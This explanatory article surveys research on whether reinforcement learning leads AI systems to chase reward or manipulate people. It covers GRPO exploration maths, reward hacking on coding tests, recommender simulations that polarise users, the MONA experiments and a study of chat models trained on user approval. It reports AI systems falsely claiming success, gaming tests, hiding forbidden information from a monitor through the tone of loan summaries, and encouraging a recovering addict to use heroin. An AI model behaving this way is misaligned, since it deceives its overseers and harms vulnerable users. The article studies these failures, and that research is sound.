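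Training might also miss a rare lie because it reinforces another way of earning approval first. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts by choosing them 5%, 1% and 94% of the time, training converges quickly on the best one. If it starts by choosing the second-best action 5% of the time and the best only 1%, training takes a very different path. A tactful report of failure with a suggestion for what to try next could be the assistant's second-best action. If users liked it almost as much as a false claim of success, the assistant might learn it first and then have little to gain by lying.

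These delays may be temporary. Mei and colleagues prove that training with exact gradients always reaches the best action eventually, although the speed they guarantee falls with the square of the lowest probability that action has during training. In a toy model that the alignment research group Geodesic published in July 2026, an AI can attempt tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns full reward. When the hack starts out rare enough, the AI first learns to do the tasks faithfully, then drifts towards hacking because that is the only remaining way to increase reward. When training uses sampled answers rather than exact gradients, some runs try the hack early by chance and learn it, even from starting points where the exact gradient would have left the AI faithful after the same number of steps.

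A manipulative plan with several moves is much less likely at the start of training than a single lie. An assistant might answer a few easy questions well to gain a user's trust, find out which claims the user checks, and then put a false claim where the user won't look. If each of $k$ moves has a chance of 0.1 and the plan earns reward only when the assistant makes all of them, its starting chance is $10^{-k}$, which is one in a thousand for three moves and one in a million for six. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of situations where training also lowers the parameter for the best action in a later situation until the policy has learned the best actions in the earlier ones.

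But training may also reward the moves individually. Gaining a user's trust gets good ratings, so training can make that move common even if the rest of the plan never occurs. If three of the six moves become near-certain, the starting chance of the whole plan rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Training is therefore much more likely to find a manipulative plan that builds on useful habits than one in which every step is unusual.

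### Comparing answers in groups

Many developers now use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does when an answer can only be right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right and one sigmoid parameter sets the chance of a right answer, the update to that parameter is

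$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be the square of this, which is smaller.

The formula also applies to the failed task if a reward model gives every lie 0.9 and every honest report 0.3. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is a lie. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the update towards lying is $0.6 \times 15/256 \approx 0.035$. With the division, it is $\sqrt{15}/16 \approx 0.24$, about seven times as large. The division cancels the size of the difference between the two rewards, so a lie that earned only 0.06 more than an honest report would produce the same update.

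GRPO therefore gives a rare success more weight in the update once the model has sampled it, but does not make the model more likely to sample it. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the update is zero. At a one-in-a-hundred chance of lying, 85% of groups of 16 contain no lie. At one in a million, only about 16 groups in a million contain one. The average update is still proportional to $p$, so the time until lying takes off still grows as $1/p$, although it is about seven times shorter.

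In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive a gradient that contains the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which seems to make rare behaviour much easier to learn. When the behaviour's probability $p$ is one in a million, this factor is about a thousandth, while $p(1-p)$ is about a millionth. But the derivation uses the true average and standard deviation of the rewards, and a sampled group approaches those only if it is large enough to contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 produces only about half the update that a large group would, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69. They also describe DAPO, a method that discards groups with identical rewards and samples more, so that a lie that does turn up makes up a larger share of what the model learns from.

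Real group sizes are small by this standard. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run on a model with 32 billion parameters. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. If every question were a task the assistant had failed, a lie that it tells once in a hundred answers would appear about five times per step, while one that it tells once in a million answers would appear about once in 2,000 steps.

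A heavy penalty for drifting from the starting model can also keep lying rare, even in the optimal policy, if the starting model lies rarely enough. For a lie worth 0.6 and a penalty weight β, the optimal policy's odds of lying are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{0.6/\beta}$, which is about 400 at β = 0.1. An assistant that started by lying about one failure in a hundred would end up lying about 80% of them, while one that started at one in a million would end up at about one in 2,500. The DeepSeek run used a weight of 0.001, at which the penalty would hardly restrain such a lie. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to where it began.

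### Ways around the need to try

A system that plans can discover a good action without ever having taken it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, examines positions it has never played and estimates how likely they are to lead to a win. An assistant that planned, with an accurate enough model of its users, could calculate that a false claim earns 0.9 even if its previous chance of making one was zero. Turner's 2022 essay is about policy-gradient methods, which don't plan, although Turner expected to reach similar conclusions about methods that do.

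The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in online discussions of Turner's work that planners do pursue reward. Programs like AlphaZero are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin, and when they are ahead they give up territory or pieces to make the win safer. With enough search, errors in the program's learned evaluation of positions stop affecting its moves, and the true reward determines them. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the learned evaluation, which could favour something that merely accompanied winning in the past. The two disagree partly about what "optimization target" means, but not really about whether a planner needs to have tried a lie before telling one.

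A weaker kind of search needs no model of users. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a system writes $n$ answers and delivers the one that a reward model scores highest. It can only deliver a lie if it samples one, but if lies score highest, it will deliver one every time that happens. An assistant that lies in 1% of its answers would then deliver a lie about 15% of the time with $n = 16$, without any further training.

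Branwen also argues that a training method without planning can produce a network that plans, or at least adapts to reward on its own. Suppose only the left of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the other lever, until further training slowly reverses the habit. If the same method trains a network that receives its own recent rewards as input, and the reward moves many times during training, the network learns a procedure for finding the rewarded lever. It then switches levers after a few failures, even though its weights are frozen.

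If an assistant learned such a procedure, its developers could no longer predict its behavior only from what reward had strengthened in training. After release, an assistant that remembered its users' reactions might try several ways of reporting failure and settle on whichever pleased them. But the lever network learned to adapt because the payoff often switched levers during training, so the argument applies most directly to systems that were rewarded in training for adjusting to feedback within a task. The network also had to pull the other lever before it could learn that the payoff had moved.

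Turner argued in a 2022 essay that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward, and that by the time it acquires them, training will already have given it other aims. Turner now says that this argument overlooked pretraining. A language model has read about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have such thoughts from the start, and RLHF may well strengthen them. Turner adds that models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may come to act it out. Making a model put reward first also looks easier than it did in 2022, since a developer might just tell it to.

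The concession matters even more for lying than for reward-seeking. Human writing is full of people who say that the job is done when it isn't, so a pretrained assistant doesn't have to invent the lie, and its starting chance of telling it may be nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Lies learned elsewhere can also raise that chance. *Physics of RL*, a paper from March 2026, presents a toy model in which habits of thought carry over between training environments, and finds that training in a wider variety of environments can offset a lower starting chance of reward-seeking. Similarly, an assistant that almost never lies about spreadsheets could learn to do so from overstating its success on summaries, where false claims started out more common and fewer people caught them. The toy model assumes that habits carry over, so how far they do in real language models still has to be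 tested.

### Gaming a test without wanting reward

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and many people took this as evidence against Turner. Turner replied in a December 2025 essay that "reward hacking" had covered two different behaviours since researchers defined the term in 2016. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. The other is *reward optimization*, in which a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner's 2022 essay had argued only against the second. Turner thinks almost all the behaviour people have observed is specification gaming, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function,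 which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

The border between the two is sometimes unclear. One reader gave the example of an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another replied that a timer is an input to the reward, like a camera, and not part of the reward function. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might care about reward, want it as a means to something else, be repeating how AIs talk in stories, or just mean that it wants to do well.

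A false report of success is easily classed as specification gaming. Reward can strengthen an assistant's habit of saying "I've fixed it" after a failure even if the assistant has no interest in ratings, just as it strengthens the robot's trash routines. So Turner's thesis could be right about what trained systems want, and users could still end up with an assistant that misleads them. The essay's argument against manipulation is that reward can't strengthen behaviour the system never tries, and that depends on how likely the system is to try it at the start of training.

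Turner also predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that reliably prefers getting more reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting more reward. A system would refute this if it chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and got it by interfering with the reward process, for instance through tampering or deception.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is relevant here, although it does not meet those conditions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took models from several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward one style of code while another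 authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model writes code to suit its grader, the two copies should write differently, and the difference measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the other authority's.

This difference grew between the early and late stages of the run. It stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other. The late model's honesty also varied with what it believed graders reward, including in a test where it could finish a task only by breaking a promise. In another example, a prompt asked a model from a late stage of training for a random odd number but included stray text revealing that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

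None of this is tampering with a reward function, so it doesn't contradict Turner's prediction. But it weakens the argument from untried behaviour. A model that acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards can tell a new kind of lie because it expects the lie to score well. How likely it is to lie then depends on what it can infer about the grader as well as on which lies training has already reinforced. Which motives training tends to produce is a separate dispute.

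### How readily models learn to game coding tests

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to observe reward hacking as it emerged but had trouble getting it to happen. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. For each kind they wrote a checking program that the exploit could get past, and they also wrote a secure checker to show whether a solution really worked. Each problem contained a hint, written to look like a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

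They used reinforcement learning to train models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the models feedback and a second attempt. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the instructions told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the scores from the exploitable and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstated the hacking, because some faulty programs that weren't hacks also passed the exploitable checker.

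The researchers then switched to fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. They trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when told to look | Exploits used when not told to look |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | about 35% | under 5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | about 35% | about 25% |

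The two models were equally able to hack, but after the same examples GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to hack unasked, a difference between the two families that a test of ability would have missed. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models learned so slowly from reward because their propensity to hack changes slowly. The exploration calculation is consistent with this, since reward acts on what a model does unasked, not on what it could do if told to.

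Other researchers have not had this difficulty. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2026 study in which Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained GPT-OSS models and the open Olmo-3 models on programming-contest problems and got consistent reward hacking. EleutherAI's difficulty is therefore evidence about particular models and exploits. It shows that a model can go through a whole training run without obtaining an available reward, but the later study shows that developers should not rely on this.

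A follow-up by EleutherAI looked at how hacking begins. Its researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-OSS model on examples of exploits, rather than rewarding it for exploits, and repeatedly tested it on kinds that were not among the examples. It used an exploit in about 0.03% of attempts at the first test and about 61% at the last. The researchers then searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 early hacks, compared with 17% of 192 later ones. The early hacks looked accidental, in that the model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that fooled the checker.

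If lying begins in the same way, the first false report of success could be an honest mistake. An assistant that misreads a formula and says the spreadsheet works gets the same high rating as one that lies, and the rating reinforces whatever produced the claim. At first that may only be carelessness about checking its work, but reinforcing it makes false claims more common, and the assistant may make some of the later ones knowing they are false. The worked example left this route out because it assumed that the assistant can always tell when it has failed.

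Developers could rule out a lie as too rare for training to find if they knew how likely the model was to tell it at the start of training, but small probabilities are hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate them by giving the model the first few words of reasoning that led towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to produce those words by itself. The trend in these estimates predicted which exploits the model would go on to learn, though in a test that the researchers considered too easy. The early estimates were too low by a factor of between several hundred and 100,000. At the first test, the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, but the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. A model that lied at the true rate would do so about 30 times in 100,000 failed tasks, but developers who relied on the estimate would expect that it almost certainly wouldn't lie at all.

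## Does a short horizon keep the incentive from being acted on?

Even if a system tries a manipulative behaviour, training reinforces it only if the reward for it arrives within the horizon. In myopic training (γ = 0), only the current rating counts.

Suppose an assistant tells a user not to bother checking its work. The user finds this presumptuous and rates the answer 0.2 lower than usual, but then checks less, so more of the assistant's false claims go unnoticed and each of the next ten ratings rises by 0.1 on average. Now suppose the assistant falsely claims to have fixed a spreadsheet, which raises the current rating by 0.6. The user finds the fault the next day, and each of the next ten ratings falls by 0.2.

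| Behaviour | This rating | Each of the next ten | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging checks | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.39 |
| False claim of success | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.57 |

Myopic training discourages the first behaviour, no matter how much the assistant would gain from it later. It encourages the second, because the whole gain comes within the same exchange and the loss comes later. At γ = 0.9, both results reverse.

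### Training that is less myopic than it looks

Training can still favour long-term influence when developers set the discount factor γ to 0. Krueger and colleagues showed this with two simple tests. They distinguished incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, and made the tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one, which it can't observe.

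| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Cooperation is therefore the best policy if γ is above 1/2, and defection is best at γ = 0. The designers want the agent to defect here, because an agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own future situation, much as a recommender might accept fewer clicks while it changed its readers.

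Agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method at γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, the outer selection process from their recommender example. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward table and γ stayed the same, but the agents now often cooperated, especially in large populations with little time between selections.

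The other test involves only prediction. A model forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, and training penalises its squared error, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Such a forecast raises the expected error now by at least 0.25 but reduces it later. Models with ordinary training did not make these forecasts, while those in large populations often did.

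Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that selection happens after several rounds, when an agent has already benefited from its earlier cooperation. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient process that maximised total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Agents then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1.

However, population-based training produced cooperation even when selection followed every round. The second explanation is that an agent's present and past actions are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round and is now collecting the reward for it. Cooperation is then correlated with high reward, even though it lowers the current round's reward.

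They confirmed this with Q-learning, which here averages the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. With no weight on the future and no selection between agents, Q-learning still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs. If its successive choices were independent, defection would earn 1/2 more on average than cooperation. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, so cooperation can end up with the higher average.

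The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, but the researchers had given the agents an invented memory of a bad defection and started them as if they had just cooperated. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. Still, a recommender could make a similar mistake. If it mostly shows angry articles to readers whom earlier angry articles have already won over, its records will overstate how well such articles do with other readers.

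As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, a rival gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain myopic training, but cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

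They also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click and puts one at the top of the page. Seeing the top article always increases the user's interest in its topic, and users who like the article become more likely to return. Every recommender in this simulation therefore changes its users, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would make the changes larger.

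Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and users' interests drifted faster and further. But when Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused less drift at low accuracy and more only above 60%. They infer that only fairly strong predictors can pick up on the incentive. A developer who tested only a weak recommender would therefore have missed the problem.

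In the news service, context swapping slowed learning in recommenders without population-based training and did not noticeably reduce the drift in those with it. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the audience become different over time, so what works in one may not work in another.

### Simulated recommenders with long horizons

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to be myopic. By the early 2020s, companies including YouTube and Meta were working on recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over longer periods. Researchers simulated what such systems might do to their users.

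Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning agent to make a series of 30 recommendations, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. At each step, the agent recommended an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and received a reward of 1 if the user clicked on it. It trained on five kinds of simulated user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research on polarisation, that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

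The agent learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which the user clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because it had no way to polarise them in the simulation.

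The horizon matters in the simulation because articles that lose clicks now could lead to more clicks later. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles raised the user's interest in left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. They would lose 2.4 expected clicks in total, but each later left-wing article would gain an extra 0.35, so seven of those would make up the loss. A myopic learner would count only the 0.3 lost each time.

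The gain from tampering was small. A cruder policy that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stayed with the best-performing source earned about as much reward. Yet the agent kept learning the polarising strategy when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had deliberately chosen a form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimal policy. The neural-network version, which is more practical on a large platform, might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. Their result doesn't show whether a large recommender would explore enough to find the polarising strategy.

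*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and users choose less randomly in some regions than in others. Users are easier to engage when their choices are more predictable, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting their preferences towards those regions.

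The researchers scored the recommended items in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
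| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users away from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region. Judged by those initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. For the last column, the researchers added the other two scores to the training objective, which reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to their initial preferences.

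The myopic recommender also moved users towards the same region, though less strongly. A short horizon removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later reward, but recommendations can still change them. Many common recommendation algorithms assume that preferences stay fixed, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats the changes these algorithms cause as unintended side effects.

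These simulations are several years old, and they show that a system can act on the incentive under conditions that favour doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the polarisation that their agent exploited. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this.

### Longer horizons can also remove an incentive

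In the ratings table at the start of this section, a longer horizon made lying unattractive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. It studies settings where a person's preferences determine the reward and the AI can change those preferences, and finds that lengthening the horizon can have three effects.

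First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent with a three-step horizon can't complete a five-step plan during training.

Second, a longer horizon gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the drawbacks. In one of the paper's examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and gives it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so converting him is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps.

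They prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, influence is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the higher reward continues indefinitely.

Third, a longer horizon can discourage some kinds of influence by taking into account the reward they lose later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a recommender with a one-step horizon should show it, while one with a longer horizon should avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon discourages harmful influence only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. It doesn't when users never discover a lie, or when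 they come to like how the system has changed them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### What researchers have measured on real platforms

Experiments with real people have since found smaller and less uniform effects than the simulations might suggest. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a video site that imitated YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos from either balanced or slanted recommendations. In the slanted version, three of every four options came from the same side as the last video. The slant changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but it had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes,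 so the experiments provide little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a deployed system for longer. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

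Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, which led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following the activists after the algorithm was switched off. This may also help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

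The X experiment shows that a deployed recommender can change people's opinions, but not whether training rewarded the change. A feed that promoted whatever drew the most engagement that day could have the same effect without an incentive to change what its users would want next month. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare recommenders that differ only in their horizon, as the simulations did. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds more evidence that recommendations narrow what people see than that they isolate people completely.

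A recommender can also learn from a lasting change in behaviour that someone else started. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed how users behaved, the recommender learned from the new behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and the change in engagement outlasted the campaign. The campaign had already produced examples of the more engaging pattern, so the recommender didn't have to discover it through its own exploration.

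### Looking ahead only through an overseer's approval

A myopic agent has an obvious weakness: it may not learn to do useful things that pay off later, such as writing good tests before writing a program. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent optimises one step at a time, and an overseer supplies the foresight:

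$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left[r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The formula doesn't include the agent's actual future rewards, so the agent can learn to prepare for later steps only in ways that the overseer already expects to be useful. An assistant trained this way would earn approval for telling users not to check its work only if the overseer thought that was good advice.

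The Google DeepMind team tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Their training scores were high, but their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA agents scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

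Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. When a MONA agent wrote an easy test, it got no credit for the points the test would earn it in the next step.

The second setting involved misleading a monitor. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The monitor, another model, read everything the first model wrote and penalised any reference to nationality.

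Agents with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never objected, yet the agents scored higher than they could have without using nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agents' performance fell sharply. MONA agents did about as well as was possible without the forbidden information, and swapping nationalities did not affect their performance.

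In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, which limited what it explored. The horizon determined whether passing the information along increased the agent's reward, but how the agent passed it along probably depended on the model's existing tendencies.

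In the third setting, the researchers tested different horizons directly. An agent on a grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

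MONA's protection depends on what the approval is based on. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy could also respond to a sceptical tone. Approval has to reflect what looks sensible in advance, because approval based on outcomes again rewards influence whose benefits come later.

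This restriction can keep a system from finding the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the optimal policy if the overseer had perfect foresight, which real overseers lack. They give the example of a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. They proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For the systems of early 2025, they preferred closer monitoring to MONA.

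MONA does not guarantee good behaviour over several steps either. An agent may carry out the first part of a harmful plan because that part happens to score well, or bring manipulative habits from elsewhere in its training. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, since an action that only looks promising earns approval immediately. The graphical test for control incentives confirms that MONA removes the incentive to control later situations and rewards but leaves the incentive to control current approval.

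How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what developers count as a step. If an agent works all afternoon for a single score and its developers treat the afternoon as one step, MONA does not prevent a deception that begins and ends within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. A chat assistant rated after every answer already has small steps, and its training is often already myopic, but a flattering or falsely confident answer can still receive its full reward immediately.

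## What do models learn when users' approval is the reward?

Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This feedback costs developers nothing, and training on it can increase use of the service. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models learn when users' approval is the reward.

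### Training on simulated approval

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Deploying each updated version of the model to real people would have been expensive and, on some of the topics, ethically questionable, so another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers generated about 130,000 opening situations and never gave the model the same one twice.

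The situations came from four settings. In *therapy talk*, a user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and rates answers that encourage it highly. In *booking assistance*, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give low ratings when they hear about it. In *action advice*, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In *political questions*, users like answers that agree with them.

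In each round of training, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the model more likely to give answers like those in the first group and less likely to give answers like those in the second. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

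| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The model earned these gains largely by misleading people or encouraging them to do harm. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner, although it had received an error message with an instruction not to give false information. In other bookings, it ignored the error and kept asking for details, or suggested the trip might not be worth taking. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the model played down the danger and suggested taking a break.

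The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only trained models to imitate the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models needed hardly any foresight. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and did not make the models much more harmful.

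### How rare was the behaviour at the start?

Before training, the model's behaviour was "almost entirely unproblematic", apart from some cases in action advice and a fairly high rate of agreement with users on politics. Harmful behaviour took hold within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. With exploitable users, the model eventually behaved harmfully in 100% of conversations on the most dangerous therapy topics.

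This seems to contradict the argument that reward rarely reinforces rare behaviour, since KTO explored only by random sampling and the model's safety training opposed most of the behaviours that users rated highest. However, selecting the best conversations can make rare behaviour common very quickly. Suppose the model starts out lying about one failed booking in 1,000, and that lies always get the highest ratings. Keeping only the top sixteenth of those conversations makes lies 16 times as common among the positive examples. If the model copied those proportions exactly, it would lie in 1.6% of those conversations after one round, about 26% after two and all of them after three.

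The model still has to produce a first lie before training can reward it. In a typical run, Williams and colleagues sampled only 160 opening situations per environment in each round, so a one-in-a-million lie would almost certainly not turn up in the first few rounds. The models learned quickly, which suggests that the behaviour, or something close to it, was not that rare. The researchers suspect that KTO is good at picking up small differences between harmless answers. A slightly more sympathetic answer may get a slightly better rating, and the next round can build on that answer.

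### Exploiting two users in a hundred

In real conversations about addiction or anger, many people would prefer honest advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore trained a model on therapy conversations with a mix of users. Most rated supportive but responsible answers highly, while a minority, as small as 2%, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that minority and continued to give the other users appropriate advice.

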